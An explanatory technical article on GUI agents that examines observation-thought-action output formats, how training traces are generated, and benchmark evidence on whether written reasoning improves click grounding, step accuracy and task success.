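# Observation, thought and action outputs in GUI agents, and whether written reasoning improves the grounding of actions

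## How a GUI agent turns a screen into an action

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical user interface, meaning the windows, buttons and text boxes that people use. Given an instruction such as "change my flight to Tuesday", the model looks at the screen and carries out the task by clicking, typing and scrolling. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines GUI agents as those that perceive and act mainly through graphical interfaces, as opposed to a command line or a programming interface.

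Companies automated office software long before language models, using fixed rules that failed on any case they didn't cover. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes two later generations of systems. The first combined a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 with hand-written prompts and separate modules, and the second trained a single model to do everything. Many earlier agents read the code behind a page instead of a screenshot. That code can run to 800,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), and it often leaves out things the user can see. An agent that works only from screenshots avoids these problems, but it has to find every button in the image.

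Many developers train such agents to write a description of the screen (the observation), then some reasoning about what to do (the thought), and then the executable command (the action). The observation and the thought together make up the trace. Whether writing a trace first improves the agent's clicks, as one might expect, depends largely on how improvement is defined.

### One turn of the loop

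The phone agent in *Imagine to Act* (2026), for example, receives the user's goal, the current screenshot and a running record of progress at each step. It selects one action, which a standard Android control tool carries out. The new screenshot and an updated progress note go into the record, and the process repeats until the agent issues a command that ends the task.

The action is a short piece of text. One phone-agent prompt in *GUI-CC* (2026) requires exactly one action per turn, with positions given in pixels from the top-left corner. A tap then consists of the word "tap" and two numbers, and a scroll needs a direction. UI-TARS, an agent built by Qin and colleagues, gives positions relative to screen size so that one format fits many devices. It also has an action for handing control back to the user, for instance at a login page.

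Stated once as a formula, the agent is a policy, a probability distribution over the next action:

$$p(a_t \mid g, h_t, s_t)$$

Here *g* is the instruction, *h* the history, *s* the screenshot and *a* the action, all at step *t*. A direct-action output comes straight from this distribution. An agent that first writes a trace *z* samples twice:

$$p(z_t, a_t \mid g, h_t, s_t) = p(z_t \mid g, h_t, s_t)\; p(a_t \mid g, h_t, s_t, z_t)$$

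Any benefit within the step has to come through the last factor, where the action depends on the trace as well as on the screenshot. The trace contains no fresh information about the screen, because the model produced it from the same inputs. It can only put what the model already has into a more useful form, or a less useful one if the description is wrong. (Many papers call the screenshot the "observation". Here the word always means the written description.)

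Screenshots take up a lot of a model's input, so UI-TARS keeps only the last few, within a budget of around 32,000 tokens, but it keeps every earlier thought and action. Once a screenshot is dropped, the agent's only record of that screen is in the thoughts and actions it wrote.

### Two meanings of "grounding"

Researchers use "grounding" in two senses. Spatial grounding means that the click lands inside the element the agent is targeting. Grounding can also mean that the agent chooses its action based on what the current screen shows, rather than on which action usually comes next.

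Suppose the instruction is to send Priya the March invoice, and the screen shows an email draft addressed to her. The attachment is called "invoice_february.pdf", with a tiny cross beside it for removing the file and a large Send button below. One agent clicks the exact middle of Send, and Priya gets the wrong invoice. Another agent correctly notes that the attachment is the February invoice and aims for the cross, but it clicks eight pixels too far to the left, on the file name, which opens a preview.

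Practice at finding buttons would help the agent that missed its target, but not the one that pressed Send. Written reasoning may well help only the second agent, because the first had already worked out what to click. A sentence about the attachment could have stopped the second from sending the wrong email.

### Three outcomes and how testers score them

Localisation accuracy measures only whether the model clicks in the right place. Each test item pairs a screenshot with a short phrase, such as "the new project button" (*GUI-Actor*, 2025). Annotators draw a box around the right element, and the model outputs a point. *GUI-Libra* (2026) counts the item as correct if the point falls inside the box, so a miss by one pixel scores the same as a miss by half a screen. The phrase usually identifies the element, which leaves the model little to decide, so the agent that sent the wrong invoice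 could still get full marks on such a test.

Step accuracy also measures the agent's choice of action. Testers show the agent one screen from a recording of a person doing a task, along with the instruction and the earlier actions. The agent proposes the next action, and a program compares it with what the person did. Under the usual rule, as Qin and colleagues describe it, both the type of action and its details must match, including any typed text or scroll direction. If the person in the recording removed the attachment, clicking Send would be marked wrong. Discarding the draft and starting again would also be marked wrong, even though it would work, because the recording shows only one way to do the task.

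Task success is the share of whole tasks that the agent completes in running software. The agent works until it stops or runs out of steps, and then a script usually checks the result. A misplaced click doesn't lower the score if the agent notices and recovers. Task success is the outcome users care about, but it is also the hardest to interpret. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In most of these cases the scoring program had rejected a valid result, and in the rest the task itself was broken. Among the genuine failures, bad planning and failure to check results were more common than errors in execution and grounding. If that holds generally, an agent could get noticeably better at clicking without finishing many more tasks.

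*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) splits more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals so that a tester can see where a run went wrong. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld benchmark.

Localisation accuracy and step accuracy normally come from offline benchmarks, which use recorded screens. Task success here comes from live benchmarks, where each action changes the next screen. The two kinds of benchmark can give conflicting results, partly because an agent in an offline test never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

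### The benchmarks and where they stand

Two of the standard tests measure localisation. ScreenSpot-v2 has 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens. Its targets are fairly large, with a median of 85 pixels according to *AdaGround* (2026). ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 instructions from 23 professional applications on high-resolution displays, and its median target measures 24 pixels on the shorter side. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) puts the average target at 0.07% of the screen's area, compared with 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot.

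When ScreenSpot-Pro appeared, the best existing model scored only 18.9%, and UI-TARS set a record in early 2025 with 38.1%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports that the model scored 92.7% without tools. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 93.17% for the same model, and 95.60% for its own system on ScreenSpot-v2, so both tests now leave little room for improvement.

AndroidControl and Multimodal-Mind2Web are offline benchmarks that measure step accuracy on recorded tasks, the first in Android apps and the second on websites. In AndroidControl, the tester can give the agent only the overall goal or add an instruction for the current step, which leaves the agent less to work out. OpenAI's launch tables include no step-accuracy score for either benchmark. These scores are most useful for comparing versions of one model and much less useful for judging what the best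 agents can do.

In early 2025, UI-TARS completed 46.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a live Android benchmark, compared with 34.5% for GPT-4o. Newer results vary a lot by app. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026), an agent restricted to the screen completed an average of 15.3 of 17 calendar tasks, but only 6.3 of 10 tasks in a recipe app.

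OSWorld-Verified tests desktop work. The original benchmark, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has 369 tasks in real applications, each with its own checking script. People could do 72.36% of them and the best model at the time 12.24%. The team repaired faulty tasks in July 2025 and added "Verified" to the name. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, ranks Intelligence-Indeed Agent first with 90.2%, but that system can also run code. Among models that work through the screen alone, Claude Fable 5 leads with 86.0%. Steel.dev, which tracks mostly developers' own figures, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1%. The largest UI-TARS model of early 2025 scores 27.1% on the official list. An experiment from that period that raised an agent's score by five points used a far weaker system than today's, so its result may not carry over.

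Live tests have started to use longer tasks. *OSWorld2.0* consists of 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours each. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, the leaderboard counts fully completed tasks and also gives a partial score based on about 27 checkpoints per task. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score on the subset of tasks that run without internet access.

### Reasoning first, then acting

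The practice of writing before acting comes from work on text. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solve more arithmetic and logic problems if they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a technique called chain-of-thought. A language model produces one token at a time, and uses everything it has written so far as input for the next token. Once "17 × 4 = 68" is in the text, the model can use the 68 without working it out again.

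Later that year, Shunyu Yao and colleagues applied the idea to agents in ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model writes a thought, takes an action, receives the result from its environment and uses it to write the next thought. Qin and colleagues modelled the thoughts in UI-TARS on this pattern. They call acting without thoughts "System 1" and acting with them "System 2", after the psychologists' terms for fast and slow thinking.

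Results from text tasks don't necessarily carry over to screens. In ReAct's text tasks, the environment returns words, such as a passage from an encyclopedia. A GUI agent gets an image, so the model has to write any text observation itself, and that observation will include any mistakes it makes in reading the image. Intermediate steps in arithmetic also bring a model closer to a number it can copy out, whereas a sentence like "the cross is to the right of the file name" may narrow the search but doesn't give the pixel coordinates to click.

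### How developers train the output

Supervised fine-tuning starts from example outputs. For each one, training raises the probability that the model assigns to exactly those tokens, by minimising

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, g, h, s)$$

where *y* is the example output, token by token. When the examples come from recordings of people at work, researchers call this behaviour cloning. Every token normally counts the same. An action may take only 10 to 20 tokens, a range that Bai and colleagues give for one agent. Put a 150-token trace in front of a 15-token action, and 91% of the tokens in the sum belong to the trace. The formula also ignores distance. If the example clicks at 412 and the model prefers 413, it gets no credit for being close, even though both points are on the button.

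Reinforcement learning drops the example output. The model samples outputs of its own, a program gives each one a reward, and training pushes the model toward those that scored well. Much of the work on GUI agents uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares several outputs for the same input with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

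The result, *A*, is the "advantage" of output *i*, and *r* is its reward. Take the email draft again, with the instruction "remove the attachment". Say the cross occupies a box from 600 to 624 across and from 300 to 324 down. The reward is 1 for a click inside the box and 0 for anything else, and the model samples four outputs:

| Sampled action | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Click at (611, 309), on the cross | 1 | +1.73 |
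| Click at (592, 312), eight pixels too far left | 0 | −0.58 |
| Click at (900, 700), on Send | 0 | −0.58 |
| Type "March" | 0 | −0.58 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from the mean reward, 0.25, and the standard deviation, 0.43. Training then makes the tokens of the successful output more likely and those of the others less likely, usually with a limit on how much one update can change the model. If all four outputs had hit the cross, or all four had missed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that screen.

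The near miss and the click on Send get the same penalty here, although one is a spatial error and the other is a bad decision. Because the advantage applies to the whole output, training would also make a false description of the screen more likely if the successful sample had opened with one.

Reinforcement learning can improve accuracy beyond what supervised training achieves. In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026), it raised ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy from 75.02% to 81.15% in one model and from 78.56% to 80.39% in another. Both models could zoom in on parts of the screen, so the gains aren't evidence that written reasoning itself improves grounding.

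### The question in three parts

The record scores also don't show whether written reasoning improves grounding. OpenAI reports the best result across all levels of reasoning effort, but gives no matching figure for the same model acting directly. To isolate the effect of a reasoning trace, a study has to test the same model on the same screens with and without the trace, changing little else.

Such a comparison can test whether a trace improves localisation, so that an agent that has already chosen the cross hits it more often. It can also test whether a trace improves the choice of action, so that the agent chooses the cross instead of Send. Or it can measure task success, which here means whether Priya ends up with the March invoice.

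## Training agents to write an observation, a thought and an action

Recordings of people using phones and computers contain screenshots and clicks but no reasoning. To train an agent to write an observation and a thought before each action, developers need examples, which they usually have another model write afterwards. In most cases that model is shown where the person clicked, which limits what an agent can learn from the examples about choosing and placing a click.

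### One step on a phone

Suppose a user wants dark theme to come on by itself at night. The agent has opened the Settings app and tapped Display. The next screenshot, 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high, shows a list of options, and the "Dark theme" row has a switch at its right-hand end. On this phone the switch turns dark theme on immediately, while a tap on the words opens a page where the user can set a schedule. A complete output for this step could look like this:

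| Field | Output |
|---|---|
| Observation | The Display page of the Settings app is open. It lists brightness, screen timeout, dark theme and font size. Under "Dark theme" is the note "Will never turn on automatically". The switch at the right of that row is off. |
| Thought | I have reached the Display page, and the dark theme row is here. The switch would turn dark theme on now and leave it on, but the user wants it only at night. The note suggests that there is a setting for automatic changes behind this row. I should open it and look for a schedule. |
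| Action description | Tap the words "Dark theme", to the left of the switch. |
| Action | tap(320, 1070) |

*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions that its desktop agents receive for each field. In the observation, the agent should name the open application and window, describe the layout, and list menus, buttons, text fields, pop-ups, error messages and anything else that might be relevant to the goal. In the thought, it should review its progress, look for mistakes in earlier steps, compare possible next actions, pick one and predict its effect. The action description should identify the element by its label, or else by its shape, colour or position, and must not contain coordinates. The coordinates come last, in a line of code, as fractions of the screen's width and height, so the tap above would become (0.296, 0.446).

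In the example, the observation mentions a switch and a note about automatic changes, and the model uses both facts in its thought to rule out tapping the switch. The action description then states the decision in a short phrase, much like those in localisation tests. But neither coordinate, 320 or 1,070, appears in the text above the action. The model still has to find the words "Dark theme" in the screenshot. If it wrote the same text and then tapped (940, 1070), it would hit the switch.

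### How the formats developed

Many early phone agents kept a record of their past actions as bare coordinates, such as "click on (0.17, 0.89)". It is hard to tell from such a record what the agent clicked, or why. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Android in the Zoo*, proposed a format called Chain-of-Action-Thought to fix this. It has four fields:

- The screen description covers the type of screen and its main apps or controls.
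- The action think field relates the screen and the history to the user's request, and suggests what to do.
- The action description names the element that the agent is about to use.
- The action result explains what the action achieved, after a comparison of the screens before and after it.

An agent can't write the action result until it has acted, so that field becomes part of the input for the next step. The dataset has 18,643 annotated screens from 2,504 tasks in more than 70 apps. Most screen descriptions are 80–120 words long, and most action think fields are 30–70 words.

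Zhang and colleagues suggest that if the action think field is good enough, the agent can choose its action from that text alone, as *p*(action | action think). This is plausible for a command like "press the back button". For a tap, the agent still needs the screenshot to find where to tap.

Their training set-up also differs from that of later agents. They included a screen description written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, in the input of the small model they trained, which learned to produce only the action think field, the action description and the action. Any gain from screen descriptions in those experiments would show that a small model can use a stronger model's account of the screen, not that an agent benefits from describing the screen to itself.

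In *Aguvis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) moved the reasoning into the output of a single agent that works only from screenshots on phones, websites and desktops. They call this reasoning an inner monologue. In their data, a brief thought and a one-sentence description of the action come before the command, and a longer version adds an observation. They train the model in two stages, first to find interface elements and then to plan and reason.

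The UI-TARS format is simpler, with only a thought and an action at each step. Qin and colleagues wanted the thoughts to follow particular patterns, such as splitting a task into parts, noticing when a part is finished, and recognising and correcting mistakes. UI-TARS learned to describe screens in separate exercises, by writing detailed captions for screenshots, but it doesn't have to write one before each click.

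OpenCUA has three levels of output, which build on the Aguvis format:

- L1 consists of the action description and the command.
- L2 adds a thought before them.
- L3 adds an observation before the thought.

Wang and colleagues train on a mixture of L1, L2 and L3, and normally have the finished agent write L2. They mix the three because L1 is most directly connected to the command, while L3 contains more information about the screen but may also describe things irrelevant to the task.

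One training example shows how the L1, L2 and L3 versions differ. The task is to look up a word from a document on Wikipedia and add the description as a footnote. At the fifth step, the browser shows a Google page with the results of an old search for "gpt", and the correct action is to click the search box. The L1 version describes this action in one sentence. The L2 version adds a thought of about 300 words, including a list of the steps completed so far. The L3 version also describes the search results, the browser tabs and a question about whether ChatGPT is free. All three versions give the same coordinates for the click.

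*GUI-Libra* merges the observation and the thought into a single "think" block, followed by an "answer" block in JSON, a standard format for structured data. For the dark theme step, the answer block would look roughly like this:

```
{"action_type": "Click",
 "action_description": "Open the dark theme settings",
 "action_target": "The 'Dark theme' row",
 "value": "None",
 "point_2d": [320, 1070]}
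```

Here the action itself contains the action description and the name of the target, so both stay if a developer removes the think block. OpenCUA's L1 likewise keeps the sentence about the search box before the coordinates. In these projects, a model that outputs an action directly still names its target in words before it gives the position. A comparison with and without the trace therefore measures only what the longer text adds to those words.

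### Writing a trace for a recorded click

For OpenCUA, people recorded 22,625 tasks on their own computers, averaging 18.6 steps each. Software merges the thousands of raw mouse movements and key presses into a short list of actions, such as one drag or one typed string, and pairs each action with a screenshot from just before it. For clicks, it uses a frame from before the mouse started to move, because in a later frame the pointer might already be on the right button, and the model could learn to look for the pointer.

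Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, writes the traces and receives the information that this step hides. It works in three roles, which Wang and colleagues call the generator, the reflector and the summarizer.

The generator writes the observation, the thought and the action description. It receives the goal, the earlier actions, comments on the earlier steps, the screenshots and the recorded command. For mouse actions, it also receives a red marker where the person clicked and an enlarged patch of the screen.

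The reflector compares the screenshots from before and after the step and checks whether the command and the new text fit the screen. If the person made a mistake or did something unnecessary, the reflector explains why, and training skips that step. If the step is sound, the reflector describes what changed on the screen. The generator receives these comments when it writes later steps, so it can begin a thought by acknowledging that the previous click was wrong. The recordings can therefore include mistakes, and a person who opens the wrong menu and closes it again provides an example of recovery.

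The summarizer works on the whole recording. It rewrites a vague goal to match what the person did and scores the recording for difficulty, efficiency and fit with the goal. All this costs about 60 US cents per task, or roughly three cents per step.

*GUI-Libra* used existing public recordings, mostly from phones. Removing incomplete recordings, very short or long ones, and actions that didn't fit the format left 19,000 recordings with 170,000 steps. Xu and colleagues had earlier given GPT-4o the instruction, the previous actions and the current action, and asked for a brief thought and a one-sentence description. The *GUI-Libra* prompt adds guidance on describing the screen, reflecting on progress and planning, along with rules about the format and the action. *GUI-Libra* also compared traces from GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and found that their quality differed substantially.

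The generator in this pipeline receives the recorded action as a reference and may choose a different one if it can justify the change. This makes its reasoning less bound to a predetermined action, but the coordinates always come from the original recording. If the person tapped "Dark theme" and the generator's reasoning supports a different row, the training example will pair reasoning about one element with the coordinates of another. Some recordings also have wrong coordinates. The pipeline therefore includes two automatic filters.

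For the first filter, Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, predicts the action for each step ten times. If fewer than three predictions match the recorded action, the team drops the step. This removes many bad labels, but it also removes correctly labelled steps that the small model often gets wrong. If the model predicts the correct action one time in five, a correctly labelled step has about a 68% chance of being dropped. The remaining data will tend to favour steps that a small model can already do, which may well be the steps where reasoning matters least.

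The other filter checks the coordinates. Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family, receives the screenshot and the name of the target and draws a box around the element. The filter keeps the step only if the recorded point falls inside the box. This directly tests whether the words are enough to find the element, as they would need to be for a trace to help with localisation. However, it tests only the short target name, not the reasoning. It can also miss distinctions that matter. For "the 'Dark theme' row", the model might draw a box around the whole row, including the switch, so a tap on either the switch or the words would pass.

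The two filters left 81,000 steps from 9,000 recordings, a little under half of the original data. About 60% of the remaining steps are clicks.

### Reasons that come after the decision

A generator that is shown a red marker on the words "Dark theme" only has to explain the tap, not work out where to tap. It might produce the careful thought in the table, or it might write, "I can see the dark theme option, which is exactly what I need. Tapping it is the logical next step." The second thought is true and leads to the right action, but it mentions neither the note nor the switch, so it would fit a tap on the switch equally well. An agent that learns to write such thoughts gets no help from them in choosing between the words and the switch.

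Qin and colleagues recognised this problem in their own data. They first wrote thoughts for UI-TARS with a method called ActRe, in which a model receives the instruction, the earlier steps and the correct next action, then writes a thought that leads up to that action. They warn that such a thought may match the action only on the surface, with no causal connection to it.

Their remedy was to generate thoughts without revealing the recorded action. They gave an early version of UI-TARS the same screen and history, had it write several thoughts, each followed by an action, and kept a thought if its action matched the recorded one. This method, which they call thought bootstrapping, prevents the model from working backwards from the known action, but it doesn't guarantee that the thought caused the action. If the early model picks the right action one time in ten, whatever it writes beforehand,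 ten attempts will produce at least one match about 65% of the time, and the accompanying thought could be irrelevant. The method also produces no thoughts for steps that the early model never gets right, while ActRe can supply one for every step.

In Chain-of-Action-Thought, the prompt for the action think field contains the request, the history, the screenshot and the screen description, but not the click. The click appears later, in the prompt for the action description, as a blue cross on the screenshot together with its coordinates. Three people then checked all the text against the recorded actions. Where they found a mismatch, they corrected the action description by hand and had GPT-4V rewrite the action think field to agree with it. The reasoning was therefore written without the click in the prompt, except where this check led to a rewrite.

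Most other pipelines give the correct action to the model that writes the reasoning. For Ferret-UI Lite, a small on-device agent from Apple, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a plan, an action think field and a reflection on progress, each in a separate request that included the human's action. They also made a short version of the trace with only the plan.

In *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), the model that writes the thoughts is given even more information. The training data comes from ordinary screen recordings in which software has detected the actions. For each one, the model receives the action, the frames before and after it, and a transcript of any speech from the surrounding two minutes or so. It then writes four to eight sentences in the first person, as if it were the person in the video. Because it has the later frame, it could write that the schedule is on the next page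 as though the person had known this before tapping. An agent trained on that sentence might learn a useful fact about Android, but it might also learn to make confident claims about things it cannot see.

Showing the generator the action that the person took has two benefits. Wang and colleagues added the red marker because it helps the generator deal with coordinates. Given only a command to click at (0.157, 0.1229), a model may well describe the wrong element, and a trace about the wrong element is worse than a shallow one. Seeing the action also means that every trace ends in the action the person took. The drawback is that nobody checks whether the reasoning would have led to that action on its own. The reflector checks whether the text agrees with the click, and a shallow justification can pass that check.

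The Google search example has this weakness in describing location. The 300-word thought explains why the agent should click the search box and identifies it as the one containing "gpt", which is enough to tell it apart from other elements. But the only clue to its position is in the observation, which places it at the top of the page. The click is about 16% of the way across the page from the left edge.

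Similar habits can appear in a finished agent. Wang and colleagues show a run in which OpenCUA installs a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. In six of the last eight steps, the thought contains a version of the phrase "exactly what I need". The run succeeds, and several thoughts contain useful details, for instance that the switch for developer mode is in the top-right corner. The repeated phrase is what one would expect from an agent trained on explanations of clicks already known to be correct, though a single run doesn't prove where the habit came from.

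A few traces come from people. When UI-TARS made mistakes on live machines, Qin and colleagues had annotators write a corrected thought and action for the faulty step. The annotators also wrote a thought and action for the following step, assuming the mistake had already happened. If the agent had closed a web page instead of bookmarking it, they would write a thought acknowledging the mistake and an action to reopen the page. The annotators could see what had gone wrong, but they had to work out the right action themselves.

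### What the model learns to reproduce

In supervised fine-tuning, the target is the trace followed by the action, so the loss for one step splits into two terms. With *x* for the instruction, history and screenshot together, *z* for the trace and *a* for the action, it is

$$L = -\log p(z \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x, z)$$

Minimising the first term teaches the model to write the trace, and minimising the second teaches it to produce the action once the trace is there. In OpenCUA's examples only the current step counts towards the loss, and the earlier steps appear as input. Because every token counts the same, a longer trace shifts the balance towards the first term. (One project changes the weights, as a later section explains.)

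*GUI-Libra* gives the average number of reasoning tokens per step in several datasets. The last column below is a calculation that assumes a 15-token action in every case:

| Dataset | Reasoning tokens per step | Steps | Trace's share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl | 11 | 75,000 | 42% |
| Aguvis, thought only | 56 | 300,000 | 79% |
| Aguvis, with observation | 85 | 300,000 | 85% |
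| GUI-Libra | 210 | 81,000 | 93% |

The 11 tokens in AndroidControl are short descriptions of the action and hardly count as reasoning. Several other collections, including Multimodal-Mind2Web, have no reasoning text. GUI-Libra's traces are by far the longest in the table, but the filters removed so many steps that it has less reasoning text in total than the longer Aguvis version, about 17 million tokens compared with 25.5 million.

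The second term of the loss also involves a mismatch between training and use. In training, the action follows a trace from the dataset, which nearly always names the right element, so the model gets plenty of practice at finding an element from a correct description. In use, the action follows a trace the model wrote itself. If that trace wrongly names the switch, the model's training has taught it to tap the switch, and these examples have given it no practice at noticing the error first.

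There is also a limit to what imitation can achieve, however good the traces are. Suppose that seven out of ten people in the recordings tap the words "Dark theme" and the other three tap the switch. Each recording then gets a trace that supports whatever the person did. A model that imitated this data perfectly would argue for the words 70% of the time and for the switch 30% of the time, and would tap accordingly. In symbols, if *q* is the writer that adds a trace to each recorded action, then

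$$p(z, a \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\, q(z \mid x, a)$$

and adding up over all possible traces gives back *p*(*a* | *x*), the same choice of actions as in the recordings without traces. (Filters can improve on this by removing some of the bad actions, but a developer could filter the recordings without adding any traces.)

Real models are far from perfect imitators, so traces can still help if they make the recorded actions easier to learn. The writer of a trace may know things that the recording doesn't contain, such as that tapping the words opens a schedule but tapping the switch doesn't. An agent that learns this from the traces could apply it to other rows in other apps. This knowledge helps the agent choose the right element, but not work out its coordinates.

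## Tests that switch reasoning on and off in finished models

Some models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering, and users can turn it off to get an answer straight away. This lets researchers compare the two kinds of output without training anything.

This comparison is cleanest when both modes use the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because the main difference is then the text before the action. Many developers instead train separate thinking and non-thinking variants, usually on different data. If the thinking variant finishes more tasks, either its reasoning or its training data could be the cause. For this reason, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models judge sources, leaves OLMo 3.1 out of its thinking comparison.

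Testing the same model with reasoning on and off also has a limitation. If the model was trained to click in only one of the two modes, it will probably click better in that mode, regardless of how reasoning would affect a model trained in both.

### Finding elements on phone screens

Zhang, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?*, tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking. They ran the same Claude model with its thinking mode off and then on, with a budget of 1,024 tokens. For Gemini they used two separately released models, so that half of the study is closer to a comparison of model variants.

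The localisation test used the phone screens of ScreenSpot, the predecessor of ScreenSpot-v2. The models had to give each element's position as a box in fractions of the screen, a box in pixels, or a centre point on a normalised scale.

| Answer format | Gemini, plain → thinking | Claude, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Box in fractions | 50.2% → 21.5% | 27.5% → 11.4% |
| Box in pixels | 14.9% → 13.6% | 2.8% → 2.8% |
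| Centre point | 53.0% → 23.3% | 6.4% → 15.0% |

The thinking version of Gemini scored less than half as well as the version without thinking in two of the formats, and Claude's score for boxes expressed in fractions also fell by more than half. Only Claude's score for centre points improved, from 6.4% to 15.0%.

That improvement is hard to interpret because the starting scores are so low. Without thinking, Claude located 27.5% of the elements when it could answer with a box in fractions, but only 6.4% on the same screens with centre points and 2.8% with pixels. It therefore had a fair idea of where many of the elements were, and much of its trouble must have been in writing positions in the requested format. Thinking may have helped it get the format right, which is a different skill from finding a button. Scores this low also leave little room for a drop, so a harmful effect would be hard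 to detect, especially at 2.8%.

Gemini's 53.0% was the best score in the test, far below what the leading systems of 2026 achieve on ScreenSpot-v2. Zhang and colleagues attributed nearly all the new errors that appeared when thinking was turned on to wrong coordinates. Their results are good evidence that thinking didn't fix this weakness in early 2025 and often made it worse, but much weaker evidence about how thinking affects a model that can already write coordinates reliably.

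### Choosing actions and finishing tasks

Zhang and colleagues measured step accuracy on a random sample of 500 items from AndroidControl. The agents received the screenshot and a list of on-screen elements with their positions, and errors in locating elements almost disappeared.

Thinking made little difference here. With only the overall goal in the prompt, thinking raised Gemini's score from 40.8% to 42.6% and Claude's from 42.4% to 43.6%. Averaged over four versions of the prompt, the gains were 0.75 points for Gemini and 2.3 for Claude. The largest change was Claude's, from 59.4% to 63.8%, when the prompt contained only an instruction for the current step. This is surprising if thinking helps mainly by working out what to do next, because the instruction already specified the next step.

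The totals don't show how often the two versions differed on individual items. With only the overall goal, the thinking version of Gemini got 10.2% of the items right that the plain version got wrong, and it got 8.4% wrong that the plain version got right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking has real benefits and real harms that roughly cancel out. That may be true, but models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so two runs in the same mode would also differ on some items. Without repeat runs in each mode, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from thinking.

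Across the four prompts, Claude lost 67 items when it switched to thinking and gained about 113. Zhang and colleagues went through the 67 lost items by hand and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of the new error | Share |
|---|---|
| The action was valid but differed from the recorded one | 47.8% |
| The agent saw only one screen and tried to go back to check an earlier one | 14.9% |
| The task instruction was unclear | 11.9% |
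| The model misread the screen | 10.5% |
| The reasoning was right but the action didn't follow it | 8.9% |
| Other errors, such as a wrong position or an invented command | 6.0% |

The first three rows, about three quarters of the cases, are benchmark errors. The audit covered only the items that Claude lost with thinking on, so it can't establish whether thinking helps more than the scores reflect. Among the items Claude gained, some of the plain version's actions may also have been valid but marked wrong, and correcting both groups could leave the difference about the same.

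Live tests avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested three agent designs on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. One design draws numbered marks on the elements in the screenshot. The other two use the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen that Android provides to screen readers. One of these two has no screenshot.

| Agent design | Gemini, plain → thinking | Claude, off → on |
|---|---|---|
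| Screenshot with marked elements | 35.3% → 32.8% | 55.2% → 64.7% |
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | 25.9% → 23.2% | 44.8% → 50.0% |
| Accessibility tree only | 39.7% → 36.2% | 54.3% → 58.6% |

Thinking raised Claude's score by an average of 6.3 points across the three designs. The gain was largest with marked elements, at 9.5 points, and the resulting 64.7% was a record at the time. In that design, Claude solved 12 tasks with thinking that it failed without it, and failed only one that it had solved without it, which is hard to explain by chance. Gemini's losses were three or four tasks per design, so they could well be due to chance. All of Claude's improvement came on easy and medium tasks, with almost no change on hard ones.

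In all three designs, the agent chooses an element by its number, and software works out where to tap. Claude's gain must therefore come from better choices or better recovery from mistakes, not from more accurate taps. These agents also write a short reason before each action whether reasoning is on or off, so the test compares a lot of reasoning with a little.

### Five offline benchmarks

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale, with newer, openly available models, in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*. They used five offline benchmarks of phone tasks: AndroidControl, GUI Odyssey (tasks across several apps), AiTZ (Android in the Zoo), and two collections from Chinese apps, CAGUI and their own HyperTrack.

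The team could switch off the thinking mode in four of the models: two versions of Xiaomi's MiMo-VL and two sizes of Alibaba's GUI-Owl agent. The table gives step accuracy in per cent, first with thinking and then without. The "7B" and "32B" in the names are parameter counts in billions.

| Benchmark | MiMo-VL-7B-SFT | MiMo-VL-7B-RL | GUI-Owl-7B | GUI-Owl-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl, step instruction | 87.2 → 89.1 | 87.8 → 90.2 | 77.0 → 86.3 | 76.1 → 82.5 |
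| AndroidControl, overall goal | 65.8 → 69.0 | 68.7 → 70.0 | 72.0 → 72.7 | 75.6 → 76.1 |
| GUI Odyssey | 56.6 → 70.3 | 59.7 → 67.1 | 61.3 → 65.2 | 70.1 → 73.4 |
| AiTZ | 57.8 → 66.8 | 60.2 → 66.9 | 60.3 → 63.3 | 58.6 → 61.8 |
| CAGUI | 65.3 → 63.8 | 68.0 → 61.6 | 60.3 → 59.4 | 65.0 → 66.4 |
| HyperTrack | 72.2 → 78.0 | 74.9 → 76.4 | 64.0 → 67.7 | 67.1 → 72.4 |

Switching thinking off raised step accuracy in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The three exceptions are all on CAGUI, where MiMo-VL-7B-RL did 6.4 points better with thinking. CAGUI's use of Chinese apps can't explain this alone, since HyperTrack also uses them and every model did better there without thinking.

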